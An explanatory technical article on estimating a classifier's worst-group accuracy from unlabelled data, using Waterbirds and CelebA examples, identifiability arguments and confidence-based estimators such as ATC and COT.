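# Estimating Worst-Group Accuracy Without Labels from Model Confidence and Agreement

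## What is being estimated, and from which data

Label-free accuracy estimation means predicting how often a trained classifier will be right on new data without knowing the correct answers. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns correctly. Measuring accuracy directly requires labels (the correct classes), which take time and money to collect because someone has to examine each input. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual form of the problem. The tester has the model, some labelled examples from the distribution that supplied the training set (the source data), and unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the model (the target data). A label-free estimator uses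 these to predict accuracy on the target data.

Overall accuracy is often not enough, because a high value can hide a small set of inputs on which the model fails. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a standard image network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training pictures, about 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 pictures show a waterbird over land, and the network misclassified 43% of new pictures of that kind.

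| Bird and background | Training pictures | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% |

These numbers come from a single training run, but *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset, reports a similar 60.0% in the worst row with the same type of network.

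### Groups and the worst group

The background in these pictures is an attribute, meaning a property of the input that has no bearing on the correct class. Its link with the class is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that the same attribute occurs with more than one class, so a model that uses it to predict one class will misclassify members of another.

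A rule that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 95%, but wrong on every waterbird over land and every landbird over water. Standard training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the training examples. Because those two kinds of picture make up only 5% of the examples, a model can reach a low average error by relying on the background.

A group is the set of all examples that share both a label and an attribute value, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. The majority groups are those in which the spurious correlation holds, here landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. In the minority groups it is broken. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, which Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, write as

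$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \mathrm{Acc}(f, D_g),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{G}$ the set of groups and $D_g$ the test examples in group $g$. For Kumar's network it is 57.3%.

Overall accuracy is a weighted sum of the same group accuracies,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} r_g \, \mathrm{Acc}(f, D_g),$$

with $r_g$ the share of examples that fall in group $g$. The weights matter a good deal. Kumar gives an overall accuracy of 85.8%, which is the plain average over a test set with many more minority pictures than the training set. With the training proportions as weights, the same four accuracies come to 97.0%. Sagawa and colleagues weight their averages by the training proportions and report 97.3%. So two papers can print overall accuracies more than ten points apart for networks that behave almost identically, and neither figure gives any hint of the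 57.3%.

A group can also be small without any spurious correlation. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes datasets in which the label and the subpopulation are correlated (cats mostly indoors, dogs mostly outdoors) from datasets in which one subpopulation is rare but independent of the label. Models can do badly on a rare subpopulation too. What follows is mostly about groups that break a spurious correlation, because in those groups a cue the model has learned points to the wrong answer.

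### Two running examples

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds, the dataset in the table, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. The test set has 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). Each type of bird appears in it equally often on land and on water, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three species labeled as waterbirds should be landbirds, so some of the apparent errors on waterbirds over land are probably correct answers.

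In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), standard training gives 95.3% accuracy on the training mix of groups, 81.2% when all four combinations of hair color and gender count equally, and 44.9% on the worst group.

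Both datasets are old for the field, but researchers still test on them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses both, along with a set of skin images in which the misleading attribute is an artefact of how the clinic took the picture.

### Confidence, calibration and agreement

Label-free estimators have to work from what a model outputs, and two quantities do most of the work.

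One is confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicts. If the output for a picture is 0.9 for landbird and 0.1 for waterbird, the prediction is landbird and the confidence is 0.9. Whether that 0.9 means anything depends on calibration. A model is calibrated if predictions made with confidence $p$ are right in a share $p$ of cases. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Formally,

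$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Calibration is useful here because the average confidence of a calibrated model equals its accuracy, and computing average confidence takes no labels. Many networks are not calibrated, though. Guo and colleagues found one 110-layer network whose average confidence was well above its accuracy even on ordinary test data.

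The probability in that formula is taken over a whole distribution, so a model can be calibrated overall without being calibrated on each group. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, all with confidence 0.95, and 950 are right, so it looks perfectly calibrated. 20 of those examples could belong to a minority group on which the model got only 10 right, while it got 940 of the other 980 right. Its confidence on the minority group would still be 0.95, but its accuracy there would be 50%.

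The other quantity is agreement, the share of examples on which two models predict the same class. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, write accuracy and agreement side by side:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{h(x) = y\}\big], \qquad \mathrm{Agr}(h,h') = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{h(x) = h'(x)\}\big].$$

Only accuracy depends on the label $y$, so anyone with two models and unlabelled pictures can compute agreement. But agreement can differ between pairs of models with the same accuracy. For example, two bird classifiers that choose between two classes might each get 8 of the same 10 pictures right, an accuracy of 80%. If they fail on different pictures, they disagree on four and their agreement is 60%. If they fail on the same two pictures, they must give the same wrong answers, so their agreement is 100%.

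### Four situations a tester may face

How much any of this helps with a minority group depends on what the tester knows about the target data. There are four cases:

1. A pure minority set. Every target example comes from the minority group, and the tester knows this.
2. A mixture with known attributes. The tester knows the background of each picture but not which bird it shows.
3. A mixture with nothing known. The tester has a pile of pictures, without backgrounds or birds recorded.
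4. No target data. The model has yet to meet its new setting, and nobody has collected examples from there.

Much of the evidence on how estimators handle minority groups comes from test sets that contain only the minority group. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten label-free estimators on 29 target datasets, most of which involve other kinds of change, such as blurred images or a new drawing style. Three are built around groups (Waterbirds, CelebA and a collection of chest X-rays), and for these the target set contains only the worst group, which is 642 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds and 180 blond men in CelebA. The estimators receive the images without labels and predict each model's accuracy on them.

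A group consists of a label and an attribute, so a tester who knows which group an image belongs to also knows its label. If all 642 images are known to show waterbirds on land, the correct answer for each is "waterbird", and the tester can compute the accuracy by counting how often the model outputs "waterbird". For a network like Kumar's, the count would be about 368 out of 642, or 57.3%. This tester has labelled data, even if the file is called unlabelled, and doesn't need an estimator.

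Nobody meets a pure minority set in practice, but it is a good test of estimation methods because it exposes errors that a mixture would hide. For example, an estimator that averages some score over the examples, as most confidence-based ones do, might put accuracy on waterbirds over land at 90%, which is 33 points too high. In a mixture with the training proportions, where waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the pictures, the same error would move the overall estimate by only 0.4 points, and the estimator would look accurate. The drawback is that a set containing only waterbirds has very different class proportions from the source data, so an estimator that relies on stable proportions may fail for that reason alone.

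Known attributes get a tester less far than one might expect. A wildlife agency that plans to use the bird classifier in an inland forest knows that every picture will have a land background. It does not know which pictures show waterbirds, so what it has is a mixture of a majority group and a minority group. If $\pi$ is the unknown share of waterbirds, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{land}} = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{landbird, land}} + \pi\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{waterbird, land}}.$$

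With Kumar's accuracies and the training proportions, accuracy is 99.0% on land pictures and 91.3% on water pictures. Even a perfect estimate for each background would therefore make land look safe, although the worst group is on land. Sorting the pictures by the model's own prediction does not help either, because the roughly 24 misclassified waterbirds would be among some 3,500 land pictures that the model has labelled "landbird", nearly all of them correctly.

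In Liang and colleagues' rare subpopulations, by contrast, the label is independent of the subpopulation. A hospital may know that all its new scans come from one type of scanner without learning anything about who is ill. If the group of interest is all scans from that type of scanner, the target set contains only that group but is still unlabelled, so the model's accuracy on it has to be estimated. If the group is only the ill patients among them, the mixture problem returns.

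If nothing is known about the mixture, the tester must also work out what the groups are. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) note in *Out of Spuriousity* that annotating groups takes a lot of labour and prior knowledge of the spurious attribute. They add that some attributes cannot be annotated at all, such as frequency patterns in an image that networks can rely on but people cannot see. Automatic annotation is a weak substitute so far. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the labels one such tool assigned to minority groups were right as little as 20% of the time.

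A tester with no target data cannot run a label-free estimator, since there is nothing to run it on. Labelled source data remain, and they can be worth more than they seem. Suppose the tester knows the attribute, and suppose each group looks the same in the new setting as in the old, so that only the proportions change. Then worst-group accuracy is the same in both places, and the tester can measure it directly on source examples kept out of training. (They do have to be kept out. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained reached 100% on the worst group of the Waterbirds training set and 60.0% on new pictures.)

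Two problems make worst-group accuracy hard to estimate. First, minority examples are scarce. Setting aside a random fifth of the Waterbirds training images would yield about 11 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues made more, which was possible only because they were compositing the images themselves. Second, the makeup of a group can change. In one experiment, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. The worst-group accuracy of PDE, a training method that had scored slightly better than its rivals on the original data, fell by about 34.7%.

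### A number or an order

Estimators can serve two aims. One is a number, an estimate close to the true accuracy. The usual yardstick is mean absolute error, the average gap in percentage points between estimated and true accuracy. The other aim is an order: given several models, say which will do best. For this, researchers use Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

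where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank by estimate and its rank by true accuracy. A perfect order gives 1 and an exactly reversed one gives −1.

An estimator can reach either aim and miss the other. Here are four invented models with their true accuracy on a minority group, and two invented estimators:

| | True accuracy | Estimator A | Estimator B |
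|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 54% | 84% | 59% |
| Model 2 | 56% | 86% | 58% |
| Model 3 | 58% | 88% | 57% |
| Model 4 | 60% | 90% | 56% |
| Mean absolute error | | 30 points | 3 points |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | −1 |

Estimator A is the better choice for picking one of the four models, because it ranks the best one first. It is unsuitable for enforcing a rule that deployed models must have at least 80% accuracy on every group, because all four would wrongly pass. With estimator B, all four would correctly fail, but the worst model would be ranked first.

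Baek and colleagues start from the finding that, on many datasets, models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy. That is enough to choose a model, but without target labels it does not show how accurate the chosen model will be. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a label-free score that ordered six medical image models with a rank correlation of 0.943 after they had been adapted to the task with source labels. With six models, that value means the score swapped only one pair of adjacent models. This is a strong result for a hospital choosing among the six, but it does not show whether the best of them is good enough to use.

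Predicted rankings are less reliable when the true accuracies are close together. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) studies a related task, ranking domains by how well a model will perform on them. The predicted ranking became less reliable on a set of Amazon data where accuracy averaged 70% with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. With so little spread, an estimator that always answered 70% would have a small error but would not rank the domains.

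In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) distinguish estimating one fixed model's accuracy on several unlabelled test sets from ranking several models on one test set. A tester who must decide whether a particular model will fail a particular group usually has one model and a minimum accuracy to meet, and so needs an accuracy figure. Much of the published evidence, however, is about whether scores fall in the right order. Yu and colleagues evaluate all ten of their estimators by rank correlation, partly because only a few published methods produce an accuracy figure.

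## What unlabelled data can and cannot determine

A tester with unlimited labelled source data and unlabelled target images would know exactly the source distribution of inputs and labels, $p_s(x,y)$, and the target distribution of inputs, $p_t(x)$. The tester would still not know $p_t(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given an input in the target setting. A quantity is identifiable if the observable distributions leave only one possible value for it. If a quantity is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not help.

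Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if $p_t(y \mid x)$ is. If $p_t(y \mid x)$ is known, the tester can average over the target inputs to get the accuracy of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose two versions of $p_t(y \mid x)$ fit everything the tester has observed but differ on some inputs. In a two-class task, take a classifier that, on each of those inputs, predicts the class that is less probable under the first version than under the second. It makes more errors if the first version is true, and the tester cannot determine from the observations which version is true.

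The proof needs only one such classifier, so a particular model might have the same accuracy under both versions. But a tester could know that only by assuming something about the unseen labels. Garg and colleagues conclude that no estimation method works under every kind of shift. Each method relies on an assumption, stated or not, about what has changed.

### Two kinds of shift that fit the same data

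Two assumptions are especially common. Under covariate shift, the input frequencies change, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, so $p_t(y \mid x) = p_s(y \mid x)$. Under label shift, the class frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so $p_t(x \mid y) = p_s(x \mid y)$.

Garg and colleagues give an example in which the unlabelled target data fit both label shift and covariate shift. Each input is a single number. In the source data, a share $\alpha$ of the examples belongs to class 0, whose inputs follow a bell curve $\phi_1$, and the rest belong to class 1, whose inputs follow a bell curve $\phi_2$. The target inputs are a mixture of the same two curves, in proportions $\beta$ and $1-\beta$. This could be label shift, with the share of class 0 changing from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, or covariate shift, with inputs under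 the first curve becoming more common while each input keeps its old label probabilities.

For example, suppose the curves have means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.9$. A classifier that predicts class 1 only for inputs above 1 misclassifies 2.3% of class 0 and 50% of class 1, so its source accuracy is 74%. Its target accuracy is 93% under label shift and 78% under covariate shift. The two differ because of the inputs where the curves overlap. An input of 0 is still equally likely to belong to either class under covariate shift, but under label shift it belongs to class 0 with probability 0.9.

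The size of the gap depends on the classifier. Writing $f$ for the classifier, the difference between the two errors is

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{cov}} - \mathcal{E}_{\text{label}} = (\alpha - \beta)\left[\int_{f=1} \frac{\phi_1 \phi_2}{p_s}\,dx - \int_{f=0} \frac{\phi_1 \phi_2}{p_s}\,dx\right].$$

Garg and colleagues write that the two errors differ for every classifier, but one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. With the threshold at 0 instead of 1, for example, the two integrals cancel and both errors are 15.9%. The mistake doesn't affect their proposition. The gap between the errors is large when a classifier assigns most of the overlap to one class, and a model that relies on a spurious correlation does something similar. In images with land backgrounds, Kumar's network labels nearly half of the waterbirds "landbird" and almost no landbirds "waterbird".

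### Two forests

The same ambiguity can do more damage in a small group. Suppose the bird classifier goes to a forest and receives 1,000 pictures, all with a land background. Among them are 20 pictures of species P, which the model labels "landbird", and 20 of species Q, which it labels "waterbird". Neither species appears in the source data. Here are two forests that would produce exactly these pictures:

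| Pictures | Model's prediction | Truth in forest 1 | Truth in forest 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 familiar landbirds | landbird | landbird | landbird |
| 20 of species P | landbird | landbird | waterbird |
| 20 of species Q | waterbird | landbird | waterbird |
| 10 familiar waterbirds | waterbird | waterbird | waterbird |
| Overall accuracy | | 98% | 98% |
| Accuracy on landbirds | | 98% | 100% |
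| Accuracy on waterbirds | | 100% | 60% |

Worst-group accuracy is 98% in the first forest and 60% in the second. The pictures, the model's predictions, its confidence and its agreement with any other model are the same in both forests. A label-free estimator therefore gives the same estimate for both, which must be wrong by at least 19 percentage points in at least one of them. Knowing the overall accuracy would not help, because it is 98% in both. Looking up the two species would count as labelling.

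### What an average implies about a small group

Label-free estimators usually aim at overall accuracy, so it is worth asking how much a perfect estimate of it would reveal. Let $A$ be the overall accuracy and $s$ the share of examples in the minority group. Minority accuracy $m$ is lowest when every error falls in the minority group, and highest when as many errors as possible fall outside it. This gives

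$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{A-(1-s)}{s}\right) \;\le\; m \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{A}{s}\right).$$

Social scientists use the same arithmetic to bound how one group of residents voted when they have only a precinct's totals.

If a group makes up 5% of the data, an overall accuracy of 95% is compatible with any accuracy on that group from 0 to 100%. At 97% overall, the group's accuracy must be at least 40%, and at 98% it must be at least 60%, the value in the second forest. Guaranteeing an accuracy of at least $m$ on a group whose share of the data is $s$ requires an overall accuracy of at least $1 - s(1-m)$. Guaranteeing 80% on a 5% group therefore requires 99% overall. For waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, the same guarantee requires about 99.8%.

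A tester who also knows the majority accuracy $M$, say from labelled source data, can do better and solve for the minority accuracy:

$$m = \frac{A - (1-s)M}{s}.$$

Dividing by $s$ magnifies errors in the inputs. If the estimate of overall accuracy is off by 2 points, the result is off by 40 points for a 5% group and by about 170 points for a 1.2% group, which is more than the entire range from 0% to 100%. For a 5% group, a 1-point error in $M$ shifts the result by 19 points. If the true values are $M = 99\%$, $m = 60\%$ and $s = 5\%$, a tester who believes the share is 4% will calculate a minority accuracy of 50%.

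### Assumptions that restore an answer

An assumption that links the source and target settings can make target accuracy identifiable again. The usual method is to reweight the source examples until they match the target data, then compute the weighted accuracy. Three assumptions lead to three sets of weights, where $a$ stands for the attribute.

| Assumption | What stays fixed | Weight of a source example | What a tester can check without labels |
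|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ | Whether the source data cover the target inputs |
| Label shift | $p(x \mid y)$ | $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$ | Whether the target inputs look like a mixture of the source classes |
| Fixed groups, changing shares | $p(x \mid y, a)$ | $p_t(y,a)/p_s(y,a)$ | Whether the target inputs look like a mixture of the source groups |

#### Covariate shift

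Under covariate shift, target accuracy is the weighted source accuracy

$$\mathrm{Acc}_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x)=y\}\right],$$

provided every kind of target input also occurs in the source data. The same weights, applied only to source examples from one group, give that group's target accuracy.

Estimating the ratio $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ for whole photographs is hard because photographs can differ in so many ways. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a few properties that the user thinks have changed. The user writes slicing functions, which are short yes-or-no rules applied to each example, such as whether an image is blurry or a sentence contains "not". The method then weights the source examples so that the answers occur as often as they do in the target data.

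This can work very well. In one test, models had to tell men from women in CelebA pictures, and the share of blurry pictures rose from 1% in the source data to 30% in the target data. One type of network was right on 97.5% of sharp pictures and 91% of blurry ones, or 95.6% overall in the target data. Mandoline's estimate was off by 0.16 percentage points on average, while the unadjusted source accuracy was off by 1.74.

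Chen and colleagues' method of reweighting source data by slice did much worse when the mix of labels changed inside a slice. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the source data, only 1.7% of pairs whose second sentence reuses only words from the first are labelled as not following. In the target data, every pair has this overlap, and half do not follow. Overlap is therefore the spurious attribute, and overlapping pairs that do not follow are the minority group. With a single slice for overlap, the average error was 16.9 points, because weighting up the overlapping source pairs mostly weights up the majority group.

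Further slices for likely non-entailment, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty cut the error to 5.9 points. A last slice, built from a classifier that separates source from target examples, cut it to 0.6 points. But Chen and colleagues had moved 1% of the target collection, with its labels, into the source data. The classifier picked out exactly those examples, so the final estimate was largely a measurement on labelled target data.

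In another language test, where the slices captured only part of the change, adjustment reduced the average error over eight models from 6.2 points to 3.6. That is a real improvement for an overall figure, but if it were used to recover the accuracy of a 5% group by subtraction, the 3.6-point error would become a 72-point error in the group's estimate.

*IW-GAE* (Joo and Klabjan, 2023) uses "group accuracy" in a different sense. It uses covariate-shift weights to estimate accuracy for groups of predictions with similar confidence. A waterbird over land that the model confidently labels "landbird" would be in the same group as thousands of correctly labelled landbirds.

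When group shares change, the covariate shift assumption that $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed is plausible for clear pictures but not for those that are hard to classify. A clear picture of a duck shows a duck on any background. For a blurred bird over land, the probability that it is a waterbird depends on how common waterbirds are in land pictures, and that share is 1.6% in the Waterbirds training set and 22% in the test set.

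*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses the assumption to estimate a model's error in a new setting, but notes that observable data do not allow a direct test of it. Comparing source and target inputs can still show that the source data do not cover the target. In the example of the two forests, this comparison would flag species P and Q as unfamiliar but would not show which forest the tester is in.

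Theory shows similar limits when training models for a new setting. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) show that assuming covariate shift is not enough to guarantee success, since the two sets of inputs must also be similar and some classifier of the chosen kind must do well on both. They construct pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one task and badly damages it in the other.

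Error bounds also depend on the condition that one classifier does well on both source and target data. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) gives a standard bound in which target error is at most the source error, plus a measure of how the inputs differ, plus a term $\lambda$, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in a chosen family can reach. In general, nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without target labels. Stavropoulos studies learners that may refuse to return a model when they detect a shift. Even these learners must accept whenever the inputs have the same distribution in both settings, although the labels may have changed completely, and in the standard version their guarantee still contains $\lambda$. Upper bounds that use a second model trained to disagree with the first also need an assumption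 about the unseen labels.

#### Label shift

Under label shift, the tester needs only the new class shares, which can be calculated from how often the model predicts each class in the two settings. But label shift fits spurious correlations poorly because it assumes that each class looks the same in both settings, which means the share of waterbirds pictured over land can't change. In the Waterbirds dataset, that share is 5% in the training set and 50% in the test set. Label shift therefore rules out the change that exposes the model's reliance on the background.

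The check for label shift without labels is also weak. It can rule out label shift if the target inputs do not look like any mixture of the source classes, but a match does not confirm it. In the bell-curve example, the mixture fits perfectly, yet covariate shift explains the inputs equally well.

#### Fixed groups whose shares change

A more suitable assumption is that the data within each group have the same distribution in both settings and only the groups' shares change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies this case, with demographic groups as the attribute. Its example is a hospital that trained a model on data from 2019 and finds in 2023 that the disease has become more common in only one demographic group. The paper shows that the model's error rate for each combination of label and attribute stays the same, and that labelled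 source data and unlabelled target data with known attributes are enough to identify overall target error. Garg and colleagues prove that their estimator, average thresholded confidence (ATC), is exact in a toy model that also has fixed groups and changing shares.

Since a tester can measure worst-group accuracy on held-out source data in this case, the target pictures are needed only for the new shares. Among pictures with one background, let $q$ be the share that the model labels "waterbird" and $\pi$ the unknown share of actual waterbirds. Then

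$$q = \pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of waterbirds that the model labels "waterbird" and FPR the share of landbirds that it labels "waterbird". For Kumar's network over land these are 57.3% and 0.3%. If the network labels 6% of the forest pictures "waterbird", then $\pi = (6-0.3)/(57.3-0.3) = 10\%$, and its accuracy in the forest is 95.5%, down from 99.0% in the training proportions.

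The method fails for the models that most need checking. A model that used only the background would label every land picture "landbird", so TPR and FPR would both be zero and the equation would have no unique solution. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) uses the term "weak identification" for a milder version of this problem, in which quite different shifts produce target inputs that are hard to distinguish with a sample of realistic size. It also shows that in more flexible families of shifts, different shifts can produce exactly the same inputs. An algorithm may still return a single answer because a penalty term favors one solution, but the penalty adds no information about which solution is true.

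With one more assumption, a tester can estimate accuracy on a group that is missing from the source data. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) relies on an anchor set, a region of inputs where the known group occurs and the missing group never does. Suppose the source data contain no waterbirds over land, and only landbirds cling to tree trunks. If birds on trunks make up 10% of the source's landbirds over land and 9% of the forest pictures, then landbirds make up $9\%/10\% = 90\%$ of the forest pictures and waterbirds the other 10%. If the model labels 6% of the forest pictures "waterbird" and its false positive rate is 0.3%, its accuracy on waterbirds is $(6 - 0.9 \times 0.3)/10 = 57.3\%$.

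Worst-group accuracy can be calculated from unlabelled pictures if the assumptions hold and the measurements are very precise. If the share of birds on trunks were 9.2% instead of 9%, the same calculation would give about 72%. If some of the birds on trunks were herons, the unlabelled pictures would not show it.

### Why more unlabelled data does not help

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) make this limit explicit for individual classes in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. For each class, the set should contain the true label in, say, 90% of cases. The method scores how badly each label fits the input and includes those that score below a threshold for their class.

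The proof uses a construction much like the two forests. Two target distributions share the same source data and the same target inputs, but in one of them a class also occurs in a region of inputs where it fits badly, so that class needs a higher threshold. A rule that uses no target labels behaves the same way in both cases, so it can be safe in both only by returning larger sets than necessary in one. More unlabelled inputs would not help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the input distribution that both cases share. The result applies when the shift is unrestricted, and Han and colleagues state that it does not rule out label-free guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a similar assumption.

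In their experiments, when a classifier moved from clip art to photographs of the same 65 kinds of object, its prediction sets contained the true label 98.1% of the time overall (their coverage), but only 19.2% of the time for the worst class. Using source labels to set a separate threshold for each class raised the worst class's coverage to 86.4%. On a different shift, from sketches to photographs with 345 classes, separate thresholds also raised the worst class's coverage, but they lowered average coverage over the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0% and nearly tripled the size of the sets. The source thresholds did not show in advance which of these results would occur.

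Target labels resolve the ambiguity, and Han and colleagues calculate how many are needed. To estimate the thresholds of $K$ classes to within $\varepsilon$, the number of labels per class must grow in proportion to $\varepsilon^{-2}\log K$, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many. If a class has too few labels, their procedure cannot set a useful threshold and includes that class in every prediction set. For 90% coverage of every class with 95% confidence, the minimum is 74 labelled examples per class with 60 classes and 42 with two. If waterbirds are 5% of the forest pictures and the tester labels these pictures at random, finding 42 waterbirds means labelling about 840 pictures.

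## Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

With a label-free estimator, a tester wouldn't have to label 840 pictures to find 42 waterbirds. The simplest estimators need only the model's output probabilities, and on many kinds of distribution shift their estimates are within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. But they rely on the model being less confident where it makes more mistakes, which often isn't true for minority groups.

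### From average confidence to optimal transport

Suppose the bird classifier outputs these confidences on ten labelled source pictures and ten unlabelled target pictures:

| Model's prediction | Source pictures | Target pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.75 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.62 |
| Waterbird | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.89, 0.65 | 0.78, 0.52 |

The source pictures show five landbirds and five waterbirds. The model got one of each wrong, so its source accuracy is 80%.

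Average confidence (AC) is the plainest estimator. It takes the mean confidence on the target pictures as the estimate of accuracy:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\text{AC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j f_j(x_i),$$

where $f_j(x_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $j$ for target picture $i$. Here the estimate is 82%. There is already reason to distrust it, because the same calculation on the source pictures gives 90%, ten points more than the true source accuracy.

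Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed a correction called difference of confidences (DoC). It starts from the measured source accuracy and adds the change in average confidence:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\text{DoC}} = \mathrm{Acc}_s + \left(\mathrm{AC}_t - \mathrm{AC}_s\right).$$

In the example, this is 80 + (82 − 90) = 72%. The correction is exact if the model is overconfident by the same amount in both settings. In their main method, Guillory and colleagues fed the difference into a linear regression fitted on labelled images with artificial corruptions such as blur. On natural shifts, such as video frames and artistic renditions, the regression reduced the prediction error by 46%. Later papers mostly use the formula without the regression.

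Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, replaces the average with a count. The tester chooses a score $s$, which can be the confidence itself, and then finds the threshold $t$ for which the share of source examples below it equals the source error:

$$P_s\big(s(f(x)) < t\big) = 1 - \mathrm{Acc}_s, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\text{ATC}} = P_t\big(s(f(x)) \ge t\big).$$

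Two of the ten source predictions are wrong, so the threshold must lie above the two lowest confidences, 0.65 and 0.75, and below the next one, 0.89. With a threshold of 0.8, the model's confidence exceeds the threshold on six of the ten target pictures, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. The calculation uses the source labels only to count errors. The estimate would be the same whichever two source pictures the model got wrong, and this matters a great deal for minority groups.

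Garg and colleagues also use negative entropy, $\sum_j f_j \log f_j$, as a score, which depends on all the class probabilities instead of only the largest. With two classes, both scores rank the examples in the same order, so they give the same estimate.

Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, add an assumption about the classes. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), assigns a label to every target picture so that the class shares match those of the source data. Giving picture $i$ the label $y$ costs $1 - f_y(x_i)$, so a label is cheap if the model considers it probable. The estimated error is the lowest average cost:

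$$\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{COT}} = \min_{y_1,\dots,y_n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - f_{y_i}(x_i)\big) \quad \text{with class shares as in the source data.}$$

Half of the source pictures show waterbirds, so five of the ten target pictures must receive that label, but the model predicted it for only two. Relabeling the three least confident landbird predictions as waterbirds makes up the difference with the smallest loss of total confidence. Their confidences of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.62 become 0.15, 0.30 and 0.38, and the estimated accuracy is 68.6%.

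Without the condition on class shares, each picture would keep the model's own prediction and the result would be average confidence. COT can therefore never give a higher accuracy estimate than AC. COT adds the condition because a mismatch in class shares means that some predictions are wrong. If five of the ten birds are waterbirds and the model labels only two as waterbirds, at least three predictions are wrong and accuracy is at most 70%, which is below both the 82% from AC and the 72% from DoC.

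A variant, COTT, applies a threshold to the costs, as ATC does to confidence. The threshold is set at 0.2 so that two of the ten source pictures have higher costs, matching the two errors in the source data. Five target pictures have costs above 0.2, including all three relabelled ones, so COTT estimates an accuracy of 50%.

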